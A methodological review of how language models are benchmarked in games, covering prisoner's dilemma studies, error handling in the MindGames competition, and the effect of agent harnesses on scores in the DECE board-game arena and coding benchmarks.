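Duan and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 stayed silent more often than CodeLlama-34B because training on human preferences had made it more moral or more concerned with the joint result. Akata and colleagues called GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish". In their study, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a program defected once, even though the program always cooperated from then on. Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-4 mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated much more when the other player was a friend.

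All three descriptions could fit a player that starts by cooperating and never cooperates again after its partner defects. Such a player looks generous with a partner that rarely defects, but selfish with one that defects once at the start. Duan and colleagues based their comparison on matches against GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Akata and colleagues' most striking result came from matches against a program designed to provoke retaliation. Since the studies also differed in payoffs, prompts and temperature, we can't tell from the published results how much of the disagreement comes from the opponent.

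The studies also differ in what counts as playing well. Suppose GPT-4 cooperates in the first of ten rounds while its partner defects, then defects in the other nine while the partner cooperates. Under the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 earns 90 points, compared with 72 if it had cooperated in those nine rounds. The partner earns 10 instead of 82, so the pair's total falls from 154 to 100. Akata and colleagues scored each model by its own points as a share of the most it could have earned, and GPT-4 came first in the prisoner's dilemma family with 0.871. A score based on the pair's total would have penalized the same behaviour.

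The regret measure used by Duan and colleagues has a different problem. It adds up what the player could have gained in each round by changing that round's action alone, so a player who always testifies has no regret. But against tit-for-tat, which stays silent in the first round, testifying in all ten rounds leads to 0 + 9 × 2 = 18 years in prison, while staying silent leads to 10. The silent player gets the shorter sentence but a regret of 20. Half of that regret comes from an apparent slip in the formula, which counts 2 for each round of mutual silence although testifying would have saved only one year. Even with the slip corrected, the measure would favour the worse strategy against any opponent who retaliates in this way.

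### What the payoffs and the ending change

In game theory, players have a reason to behave differently when they know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players should defect in it. If both will defect then anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-last round, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. Without a known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if another round is likely enough.

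How likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. Let R be the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and T the payoff to a lone defector. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability p, and a player who is betrayed will defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect R/(1 − p) in total. A player who defects now can expect T + pP/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

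p ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The threshold for the chance of a further round is 0.4 with the payoffs of Akata and colleagues. It is 0.5 in GTBench, counting years in prison as negative payoffs, and for an isolated pair with the payoffs from the three-player competition. With the payoffs of Lorè and Heydari, it would be about 0.71. A model that responded perfectly to incentives could therefore cooperate in one study's game and defect in another's, even if both games were repeated with the same chance of a further round.

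Lorè and Heydari's payoffs would cause another problem if their one-shot game were repeated. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points per round, more than the 5 they would get by cooperating every time, so steady cooperation would no longer be the best joint result. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which describes a tournament between language models and classical strategies, avoids this problem by using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments. In that study, both the models' wins and the score differential grew with the number of rounds, so match length can also affect how strong the models look.

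GPT-4 may not have responded to the ending as the theory predicts. In further experiments, Akata and colleagues found that it didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when they varied the probability of another round. It always defected after a betrayal, which matched the equilibrium for a game with a known end, but apparently not because it had worked backwards from that end.

Lorè and Heydari's other games also show that a cooperation rate can be overinterpreted. Their Snowdrift game swaps two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, so that a lone cooperator gets 3, two defectors get 2 each, and defecting is no longer the best reply to a defector. GPT-4 nevertheless played the two games very similarly. It tended to defect in games where a lone defector got 10 points, and to cooperate where each player got 10 for mutual cooperation. When Lorè and Heydari asked for its reasons, it often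 misidentified the other games as the prisoner's dilemma. A test with only the prisoner's dilemma would have shown GPT-4 mostly making the equilibrium choice, but not how coarsely it distinguished between games.

### Newer models

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models from different companies behave very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The four leading Anthropic models in the study had rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's two newest small models had rates between 1.5% and 6.3%. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments, according to meta-analyses the study cites.

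The same study found that models had become similar in games that test competitive skill. This suggests that newer models can mostly work out which strategy scores best, and that their developers' choices influence what they do with that knowledge. Cooperation is then harder to treat as a sign of ability, since a model could cooperate rarely because it calculated the equilibrium, or often because it was trained to be considerate. The clustering by company fits this interpretation, but OpenAI's low figures come from small models and Anthropic's high figures from its leading ones, so model size may explain part of the gap.

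Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma didn't predict how hard models bargained. Models that cooperated about 70% of the time demanded no less in negotiations than the others. A benchmark that used one of these games to measure general cooperativeness would not show this.

These results update what we know about which models cooperate, but they don't settle the disagreement between the earlier studies. To settle it, someone would have to run the same current models through all four versions of the game, changing one feature at a time.

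### How much wording matters

Some changes in wording have little effect. Akata and colleagues varied the order of the options, their labels, and whether the payoffs were in points, dollars or coins. Against the program that defects once, GPT-4 and its partner both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in all but two combinations, both using coins. GPT-4 also remained unforgiving under two cover stories and in longer games.

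When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. People respond to this information in a similar way. The payoffs were the same, but a defection no longer clearly meant that the partner was hostile.

Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's action before choosing its own. In their test, 195 people each played ten rounds against GPT-4, with or without this prediction step. Mutual cooperation rose slightly with the step, but participants' scores in the prisoner's dilemma didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

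Lorè and Heydari's stories had large effects, though more on some models than others. The researchers estimated how much the story and the game each contributed to predicting a model's action. The story mattered more for GPT-3.5, while the game mattered more for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, Llama 2. The conversation between friends raised cooperation in all three. A comparison of the three models would therefore depend partly on the story chosen.

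Even a perfectly rational player may have reason to consider the story. Telling a model that it is talking to a friend gives it some evidence about what the other player will do, and perhaps about whose interests it should consider. GTBench's instruction to "beat the user" is also relevant, because beating someone and serving as few years as possible are different goals in a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, for example, never finishes ahead of its opponent in a two-player match, yet it can do very well by getting others to cooperate. A model that took the instruction literally might reasonably testify more often.

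Other settings can matter as much as wording. Duan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 0.8 play itself at 0.2. The more variable version, at 0.8, scored −0.34 on their scale in games without chance, or about a third of the available points, but 0.02 in games with chance. They ran only 20 matches per experiment, so the exact figures are unreliable. They also tested different ways of asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to think before acting. The wording used in the main study did slightly better than asking for no reasoning, but all five alternatives, such as "First, provide your thoughts," did worse.

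Prompts can also affect models differently enough to change their ranking, as Xie and colleagues found with their five settings for Kuhn poker. Reporting the spread of results across several wordings would at least show readers how much a result depends on the wording. Averaging over every prompt still wouldn't be justified, because a prompt that changes a player's goal or information changes the test.

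### When a player makes an illegal move

Two benchmarks with the same payoffs and prompt can still produce different results because they handle errors differently. A benchmark may make the player forfeit the game, allow another try, substitute a random or default action, have the player choose from a menu of legal moves, or discard the match.

If an illegal move forfeits the game, a small error rate becomes a large handicap in long games. A player that makes an illegal move 2% of the time, independently on each move, has a 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, chance of completing 40 moves. Allowing one retry per move would raise this to 98% if the second attempt were just as reliable. That is optimistic, since a model that has misread the board will probably misread it again. If half of the retries failed, the chance would be 67%.

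Now suppose two players are equally good when both make legal moves, but one makes an illegal move 2% of the time and the other 1%. Each has to make 40 moves, the less reliable player goes first, and any illegal move loses the game. Only about 30% of their games finish without an illegal move. The more reliable player wins about 62% of all games, equivalent to a lead of roughly 85 Elo points. If the benchmark discarded games with illegal moves, the two players would be rated equal.

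Discarding incomplete matches can also bias a comparison. Duan and colleagues report that every combination of model and reasoning method in GTBench completed at least 90% of its matches on average, but some rates for individual games were much lower. In Breakthrough, the board game with the most possible moves, CodeLlama-34B completed 89% of matches when asked for an action alone, but only 58% when asked to reason first. At that rate, the researchers had to play about 86 matches to get 50 valid ones. The 36 they discarded may well have been the ones with the most confusing positions, so a comparison of the two methods uses differently selected matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, completion rates were 98% or 100%, so discarding incomplete matches hardly affects the results.

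Those failures occurred even though GTBench instructs models to pick from a list of legal moves. Such a list makes errors less likely but doesn't prevent them. It also gives players information they would otherwise have to work out themselves. This matters in chess, where knowing which moves are legal is part of understanding the position, but makes almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two options.

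Replacing an illegal action with a legal one keeps the game going, but how much it hurts the player depends on the substitute. A random move can lose a queen in chess, but it is an equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the software replaced an invalid choice with "cooperate". Against a defector, this gives the player one point less than defecting would and gives the defector four more. It also hides the error from the results, which list an error rate of zero for the game.

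### The MindGames competition

The best evidence on how these policies affect a ranking comes from the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, where 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. The organizers published the actions from those games, so researchers can check which agents made the errors and which benefited from them.

The first of the four games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields, and whoever wins more fields wins the round. In Codenames, there are two teams of two, and one player on each team gives one-word clues to help a teammate find the team's secret words on a board. In Secret Mafia, two of the six players are secretly in the Mafia. They kill someone each night, and the whole group votes to eliminate a suspect each day. The fourth game was the three-player prisoner's dilemma.

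An open competition ran from July to October 2025. In the final stage, held in October and November, the organizers froze the submissions and reset all ratings. One division admitted only open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, while the other had no size limit.

| Game | Treatment of errors | Games with an error, open stage | Games with an error, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Replaced with "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
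| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then loss of the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | Immediate loss for an illegal clue | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for votes; some night actions corrected | 77.9% | 50.3% |

The rates in the table don't rank the games by difficulty, because the software was much more lenient in some games than in others. The rates also count games rather than actions, and a six-player game has more chances for someone to make an error than a two-player game.

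*MINDGAMES* separates the errors an agent caused from those other players made in its games. In the small-model division of Secret Mafia, RLGaming's top-rated agent caused an error in 4 of its 130 games, while another player made one in 129. An opponent's errors led to a forfeit in 61 games. The second-placed agent, from Tungsten, caused errors in 10 of its 132 games, and other players made them in 131. Each of the top three agents played only one error-free game.

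Many of these errors were minor, such as an invalid night action that the software silently corrected. But games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve. Surviving such a short game shows little about whether an agent can deceive others or detect deception. The organizers conclude that the Secret Mafia rankings mainly reflected how well agents survived in a pool where errors were common.

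A few unreliable agents seem to have caused many of the errors. Half of all Secret Mafia games in the final stage had no errors, but the top small models had almost no error-free games. This difference must be due to the group they played in. Only seven small models qualified for the final ranking, and each game needed six players. One of the seven, from the team Order of the Phoenix, caused errors in 111 of its 132 games. With so few entrants, one such agent could affect nearly everyone's results.

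Errors seem to be much less of a problem in Colonel Blotto, and the organizers treat its ranking as relatively easy to interpret. That is fair for the top three small models, which made no errors in 446 games and had opponents who made errors in only six. The lower rankings are harder to interpret. The fourth-placed agent, from Corleone, won 39.9% of its 183 games, or about 73. Its opponent forfeited 71 games by making an error, which counts as a loss for the opponent. That leaves about two wins in the 112 games without errors. The fifth-placed agent, from Odyssean, forfeited 77 of its 79 games. An overall error rate of 8.5% can therefore hide individual results that consist almost entirely of errors.

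The organizers suggest a rule of thumb: distrust a ranking as a measure of strategy when more than about 30% of the games played contain an error and early endings typically come before half the expected length. This seems useful, though it comes from only four different games in one competition. The Colonel Blotto results suggest applying it to each agent as well as to the game as a whole.

### What the organizers changed and released

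Some changes came during the competition. In the open stage, agents could raise their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always online. For the final stage, the organizers mostly matched submitted agents with each other, fixed the baselines' ratings and required more games. These changes reduced the incentive to collect easy wins, but the organizers considered the resulting pool too small for stable ratings. They suggest having more than 15 agents active at once in each track.

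For future competitions, they recommend handling invalid actions better, separating clean games from those affected by errors, and publishing forfeits next to each score. They also recommend reporting results by role. In Secret Mafia, agents won more often as Mafia than in other roles, so an agent's total depends partly on the roles it happened to get.

The MindGames Reference Set, a frozen set of opponents released with the study, lets researchers test new agents without the live server. It contains highly ranked small-model agents that made relatively few errors. Three teams supply the opponents for Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, and four supply those for Secret Mafia. The new agent plays 198 games: 30 of Colonel Blotto, 36 each of Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, and 96 of Secret Mafia. The schedule balances seats and opponents, and fixed random seeds reproduce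 the same seating and roles each time.

Only the new agent's rating changes during these games, which gives separate studies a common reference point. A live ranking can't provide one when its players join and leave. The results must also include win rates by role and the numbers of errors caused and witnessed, so a high rating that depends on forfeits should be easy to spot.

The test is still imprecise. With 30 games of Colonel Blotto, the 95% interval on a win rate near one half is about 18 percentage points either way. For Secret Mafia it is about 10 points, but the games involve only the new agent and four reference agents, one of which plays two seats. The organizers therefore describe the Secret Mafia rating as a local estimate against these opponents.

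The reference agents are small models from 2025, and current models may beat them so often that the set no longer separates the best models from the good ones. Small models aren't always weaker, since In2AI's 8-billion-parameter model finished ahead of entries that used GPT-5 in the unlimited division's three-game track. But that model had been trained on these games, and its advantage may not carry over to others.

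### Is following the rules part of playing well?

One could object that a player who can't make legal moves isn't a good player. Human chess competitions penalize illegal moves too, and someone deploying an agent will care whether it follows instructions. On this view, removing errors from the results would make unreliable agents look better than they are.

The reply is convincing for Codenames. Every recorded error in the final stage was an illegal clue, typically one that revealed a word on the board, and the main challenge of the game is finding a clue that helps a teammate without breaking this rule. The reply is also partly convincing for Secret Mafia, where 45 errors were attempts to protect a player who had already been eliminated. Keeping track of who is alive is one of the things the game is meant to test.

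A failure is much less convincing evidence of poor reasoning when the software can't read an otherwise sensible answer. In the final stage, format errors made up 89.6% of failures in Colonel Blotto and 79.7% in Secret Mafia. Some of those replies may have been nonsense, but an agent that divided its units well and wrote the answer in the wrong format made a different mistake from one that broke the rules by trying to use 25 units. The surrounding software can often fix the format without improving the strategy. One team reported no invalid actions from its Secret Mafia system, which used two cooperating copies of GPT-5 mini. That is an advantage for the complete agent, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 mini reasons better than another model.

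An agent that always makes legal moves deserves to finish ahead of one that often doesn't, and a forfeit rule can achieve that. But this doesn't justify giving an agent credit for other players' errors. Two agents that always make legal moves can end up with very different scores if one of them meets more opponents who forfeit. Their results in games without forfeits are better evidence of which one plays better, provided that there are enough of these games and the researchers also publish how often each agent failed to finish.

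## How much of a score comes from the harness and not the model?

A harness does much more than fix badly formatted answers, and its design can change a score a lot, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking. Whether the harness matters more than the model depends heavily on which models and harnesses researchers compare. The largest published estimates of the harness's effect come from coding tasks, not games.

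### The parts that affect play

A language model retains nothing between calls, so in a long board game it can use only the past moves that the harness puts in the prompt. The harness may include every move, the last few, or a summary. A full history can eventually exceed the model's input limit, while a summary may leave out an important detail, such as a card an opponent took ten turns ago. Some harnesses also keep notes on past mistakes. Others provide tools, such as a calculator or a program that simulates positions, which do work the model would otherwise have to do. The harness may also catch illegal moves and allow retries, and a stopping rule limits how long the model can work on a move.

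Wang and colleagues built a small harness for their medical study and switched off one part at a time. Without summaries of older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 percentage points, from 44%, because the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 attempts. Removing a running plan cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the same tasks by 18 points but made no clear difference to Qwen's. When the researchers hid the tools behind a search function, Qwen found tools but then called them in a way the harness rejected in 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. It used three times as many tokens for the same score.

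The harness in *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), designed for small models, rejects a claim that a task is complete if the required files fail a test. Switching off five of its six completion checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. The problem of long histories probably carries over to board games, but the result about completion checks probably doesn't, because the engine determines when a board game is over.

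### Adding modules to video games

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models with and without extra modules in six video games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. A perception module turns the screen into text. In the four grid-based games, it reads positions directly from the game's program, so the model receives text such as "Box at (2,3)" and doesn't have to interpret an image. A memory module adds recent states and moves, and a reflection on what went wrong.

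Ten of the models could also play from images alone, which gives 60 combinations of model and game. The average score beat random play in 36 of these without the modules and in 52 with them.

Which module helped depended on the game. In Sokoban, perception alone raised o4-mini's score from 1.3 to 5.3, while memory alone left it at 1.3. In 2048, memory alone raised GPT-4o's score from 70.4 to 107.0, while perception alone raised it only to 73.3. Random play scores 100.4 in 2048, so memory mainly brought GPT-4o from below chance to slightly above it. The effect of each module also depended on whether the other was present. In Candy Crush, o4-mini scored 111 with neither, 32 with perception, 202 with memory and 487 with both, although each score is an average of only three runs and the runs with both modules varied widely.

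In *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with and without the full set of modules in four of these games. Their scores are the same as those in *LMGAME-BENCH*, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. They found a significant average gain in every game, with p-values of 0.002 for Candy Crush, 0.014 for Sokoban, 0.042 for 2048 and 0.049 for Tetris. After correcting for four tests, only the Candy Crush result stays below 0.05. Although the average rose in 2048, four of the ten models scored slightly lower with the modules, and the three largest gains went to models that had scored far below random play without them.

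The modules also changed the leader in Candy Crush. Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by 177 to 106 without them, but o3 led by 647 to 416 with them. This is weak evidence that the harness reversed a real difference in skill, because o3's scores come from single runs and neither model clearly beat chance without the modules. Random play averages 117, with a standard deviation of 52. The modules may have made the game playable enough to show which model was better.

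o3 wrote the memory module's reflections for every model, so a score for GPT-4o "with memory" includes some of o3's work. The perception module changes the test too, because a model that receives exact coordinates doesn't have to read the screen.

### Ten board games and four harnesses

The most direct evidence about current models in competitive games comes from Zhang and colleagues' board-game arena, DECE (Diverse Eurogame Competitive Environments). Eurogames are strategy games in which players build resources, compete for limited opportunities and can score in several ways. The ten games are Splendor, Century: Spice Road, Wingspan, Azul, Harmonies, Carcassonne, 7 Wonders, The Castles of Burgundy, Brass: Birmingham and Ark Nova. Agents can't talk or negotiate. On each turn, an agent receives the information visible from its seat and a list of legal actions, and returns the label of one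 action.

The main study has 480 three-player matches, 48 in each game. Each of the 12 agents plays 12 matches per game, four from each seat. An agent's score is the share of opponents it beats, with ties counting as half, so the average score is 50%. Another 252 matches have two or four players, 180 include conventional programs, and 120 compare harnesses under matched conditions, bringing the total to 1,032. One of the conventional programs, a tree search adapted to hidden information, finished ahead of 44.6% of its language-model opponents.

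The four harnesses are OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code, DSH, which the researchers paired only with DeepSeek's models, and OpenCode, an open-source harness that they used with models from several companies. Three of the models played in two harnesses each:

| Model | Score in OpenCode | Score in other harness | Difference, with 95% interval | Range of differences across games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
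| GPT-5.6-Sol | 75.6% | 75.4% (Codex) | −0.2 points (−9.3 to 8.6) | −20.8 to +29.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.3% | 70.2% (Qwen Code) | +11.9 points (3.2 to 20.5) | −33.3 to +41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2% | 60.4% (DSH) | +6.3 points (−3.6 to 16.0) | −4.2 to +25.0 |

Averaged over the ten games, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice of harness. The six models that played in OpenCode scored between 75.6% (GPT-5.6-Sol) and 16.0% (Qwen3.7-Plus), a gap five times the largest average harness effect in the table. Some of that gap may come from other settings, since the models didn't all run at the same reasoning effort. The three models in the table finish in the same order in both columns, though the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max is 17.3 points in one and 5.2 in the other.

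Results for single games are less stable. In Carcassonne, GPT-5.6-Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by 81.2% to 58.3% when both use OpenCode, but Qwen leads by 91.7% to 66.7% when each uses its own company's harness. Each score comes from only 12 appearances, and the agents met different combinations of opponents, so the harness may not explain the whole reversal.

Qwen Code's advantage for Qwen3.8-Max was concentrated in Azul, Harmonies, Carcassonne and The Castles of Burgundy, where spatial planning is central and players' holdings are public. The advantage averaged 29.7 points in those four games and zero in the other six. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups is 11.9 to 46.9 points, but this probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers examined that grouping after noticing that the agent did well in those games. More computation may explain part of the advantage,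 since the model cost about three times as much to run in Qwen Code as in OpenCode.

### A reversal worked out by hand

To compare harnesses more carefully, Zhang and colleagues ran 72 matches with two smaller models, DSV4-Flash from DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-Flash. They used Splendor and 7 Wonders, with nine setups for each game. Each setup fixed the random seed, the tested agent's seat and its two opponents, which were the same two models running in OpenCode. The researchers ran each setup four times, once for each combination of model and harness.

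In a three-player match without ties, first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and third place 0. Each combination played 18 matches:

| Model and harness | First | Second | Third | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSV4-Flash in OpenCode | 7 | 7 | 4 | 10.5 | 58.3% |
| DSV4-Flash in Qwen Code | 6 | 9 | 3 | 10.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash in OpenCode | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code | 9 | 5 | 4 | 11.5 | 63.9% |

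DSV4-Flash leads Qwen3.8-Flash by 25.0 percentage points in OpenCode but trails it by 5.6 in Qwen Code. Someone who tested them in only one harness would name a different winner depending on which harness they chose. But Qwen3.8-Flash's lead in Qwen Code is only one point out of 18, and the models would have tied if it had finished third instead of first in a single match.

The reversal reflects a difference in gains. Switching from OpenCode to Qwen Code gained DSV4-Flash nothing and Qwen3.8-Flash 30.6 points, a difference of 30.6 points. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew nine setups per game at random, allowing repeats and keeping each setup's four results together, and recalculated the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences runs from −5.6 to 69.4 points.

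This interval includes zero but also very large differences, so the matches don't show whether both models benefit equally from Qwen Code.

Qwen3.8-Flash's own gain is somewhat better supported, with an interval of 5.6 to 52.8 points. Most of it came from 7 Wonders, where its score rose from 27.8% to 72.2%. But the researchers compared the harnesses for each of two models in each of two games, and all four intervals included zero after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

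### How strong is the Splendor result?

A second matched study, with 48 matches, compared Qwen3.8-Flash with the larger Qwen3.8-Max in the same two games, with six setups per game. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.3% in OpenCode, with four second places and two third places, and 91.7% in Qwen Code, with five wins and one second place. It placed higher in Qwen Code in all six setups, moving from third to first in one and up one place in the other five.

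The average gain was 58.3 points, with a 95% interval of 50 to 75. The interval looks very precise for six pairs of matches because it was calculated by redrawing the same six setups. None of them showed a gain below 50 points, so no redraw could average less than 50. The interval doesn't account for less favourable setups that the researchers didn't play.

A sign test counts only which harness did better in each pair. If the harness made no difference and there were no ties, the chance that all six pairs would favour the same harness is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03125. Correcting for four comparisons raises this p-value to 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six out of six is the strongest possible result, so no result from six pairs could have passed the corrected test. Passing would have required at least eight pairs, all favouring the same harness. The corrected p-value is therefore a reason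 to repeat the experiment and does not show that the harness has no effect.

The rest of the data gives mixed support. In the main study, Qwen3.8-Max also did better at three-player Splendor in Qwen Code than in OpenCode, by 20.8 points. Qwen Code was ahead with four players as well, but OpenCode led by 75.0% to 41.7% with two. In 7 Wonders, Qwen Code was 8.3 points ahead in the matched study and 12.5 points behind in the main one. A large benefit in three-player Splendor is plausible, but there is little reason to expect the same elsewhere. Alibaba, which makes Qwen and Qwen Code, also employs some of the researchers, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

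### Splitting the variation into parts

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models have similar ability and the task takes many steps, scores often depend more on the harness than on the model. The reason given is that the model can respond only to what the harness shows it. If the harness drops important information or fails to report an error, even a better model may have no way to recover.

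They test this by splitting the variation in scores into three parts. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. Then

Var[B(M, H)] = Var_M[E_H B(M, H)] + Var_H[E_M B(M, H)] + interaction

The first part is how much the models' average scores vary, with each average taken over all harnesses. The second part is the same measure for the harnesses, averaging over models. The interaction is the remaining variation, which arises because some harnesses suit some models better than others. Without it, changing the harness would raise or lower every model's score by the same amount, so the models' ranking would stay the same.

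The experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. The minimal harness kept the entire history, listed every available tool and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried after certain errors. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. Every combination of model and harness attempted all the tasks twice, with these success rates:

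| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The model averages differ by less than two points, while the harness averages differ by ten. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, the expected score from the averages alone is 58.2 + 63.2 − 58.1 = 63.3%. It scored 65.5%, and the extra 2.2 points are part of the interaction. Applying the formula to the whole table gives 0.56 squared percentage points for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction, or about 3%, 88% and 9% of the total.

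Zhang, Xu and colleagues instead use a ratio, 7.8, as their main summary of the result. They divide how much each model's score varies across harnesses (18.48 on average) by how much the scores in each harness vary across models (2.37 on average). Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction between harness and model, so the ratio doesn't compare the harness alone with the model alone.

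These figures depend strongly on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. They picked three models with almost identical scores on a coding leaderboard, which keeps the model's part small, and included a deliberately basic harness, which makes the harness's part large. Without that harness, the harness's part would fall from 16.67 to 6.67, but would still be much larger than the model's. The researchers acknowledge both problems, restricting their claim to comparable models and noting that there is no standard way to choose a representative set of harnesses.

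They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. The overall effect of the harness is much better supported than the number of reversals.

In the medical study, Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They ran five models in five existing harnesses and attributed 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to the interaction and 18% to differences between repeated runs. Their models varied more in ability than those in the other study, and none of their harnesses was a stripped-down version built for the experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since each study's shares describe only the models, harnesses and tasks it tested.

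For games, the same formula applied to the four scores from the 72 matches in DECE attributes about 17% of the variation to the model, 42% to the harness and 42% to the interaction between them (24, 58 and 58 in squared percentage points). Each combination had only 18 matches, so chance alone would add about 20 squared percentage points to each part if the matches were independent. Almost all of the apparent model effect could therefore be noise, and the other two parts are probably too large as well.

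### Does the coding evidence apply to games?

Most of the other evidence that Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite also comes from coding. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gap between any two of the six leading models in the standard harness, which was at most 4.9 points. Such comparisons show that harnesses can matter a lot, but the harnesses differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature helped.

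Some of the mechanisms should also help in long games, because summaries and clear error messages help an agent keep track of its situation. A typical Ark Nova match in DECE involved 473 recorded decisions by the three players. These mechanisms should matter much less in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which has no history to manage.

Checking the agent's work is harder to transfer from coding to games. In the coding experiment, most of the improvement from the second harness to the third came from catching failed edits and fixes that broke something else. A coding agent can run a test before submitting its answer. A poker agent can check that a bet is legal, but it has no test for whether the opponent is bluffing. A harness could instead search through ways the game might continue, but it would then be doing part of the strategic reasoning.

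Other studies outside games also find that model rankings can change with the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tests 66 model-harness combinations on three benchmarks. Both the model rankings and the best harness changed with the setting, although some pairings remained strong. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports ranking reversals within a single benchmark. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, models with higher average scores tended to vary less across harnesses (correlation −0.73). But that pattern disappeared when only full marks counted as success, so it is too early to say that stronger models depend less on their harness.

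### One common harness or each model's own?

Researchers who want to compare models often give them all the same harness, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do on Kaggle's platform, so that differences in scores can't come from one model having better tools or more retries. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this design as valid but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that harness.

The main objection to a common harness is that the same software can suit some models much better than others. In Wang and Huang's tests, a model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 in their harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. Of its 54 runs in those other harnesses, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least ninety minutes. Wang and Huang designed the winning harness, so the gap may overstate its advantage, but so many early endings suggest that the model often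 stopped before its ability at the task could affect its score. A common harness would have measured this early stopping accurately but shown little about what the model could do with suitable support.

A common harness isn't always a bad compromise, though. Among the harnesses in *When Agents Fail*, OpenCode came closest overall to each model's best result, and it did about equally well for all three models. DECE's main study also shows no sign that OpenCode lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on average, but it probably lowered Qwen3.8-Max's.

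The alternative is to test each model in its native harness, the one its own company makes. This shows what a customer would get, including the company's work on tools and memory. But *Finding the Right Fit* found that the advantage of native harnesses depended on the setting. The case for testing the product people use is also weaker for games than for coding, because Codex and Qwen Code are primarily programming tools that few customers buy to play games.

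Zhang, Xu and colleagues agree that a buyer should judge the whole agent, but argue that ranking models is a narrower claim and needs its own evidence. One could object that separating the model from the harness is artificial, because nobody uses a model without one, and their distinction responds to this. The other design they accept is factorial, which means testing every model in every harness. The smallest version has two models and two harnesses, like the DECE study of DSV4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. With either design, researchers would have to publish details of the harness, such as its tools, memory, retry rules and time limits.

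A common harness seems the better default for comparing models when the gap between them is large. GPT-5.6-Sol leads Qwen3.7-Plus by almost 60 points in OpenCode, and nothing in DECE suggests that a different harness would close an average gap of that size. When models are only a few points apart, testing them in a common harness can't show whether their order would change in another harness, and testing each in its native harness can't show which part of the agent produced the gap. A factorial design can answer both questions, but the DECE example left the answer uncertain even with 18 matches for each combination.

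## Do the gains reported for strategic agent frameworks hold up?

Codex and Qwen Code are general-purpose tools, but researchers have also designed many agent frameworks to help models play games. Some have the model reason step by step, search through possible moves or predict what the opponent will do. Others have it write code that checks or chooses moves, or combine several models into one player. Most papers report a gain, but few test whether the method also helps in other games, with other models, or against a rival that uses as much computation.

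### Early tests of prompting and planning

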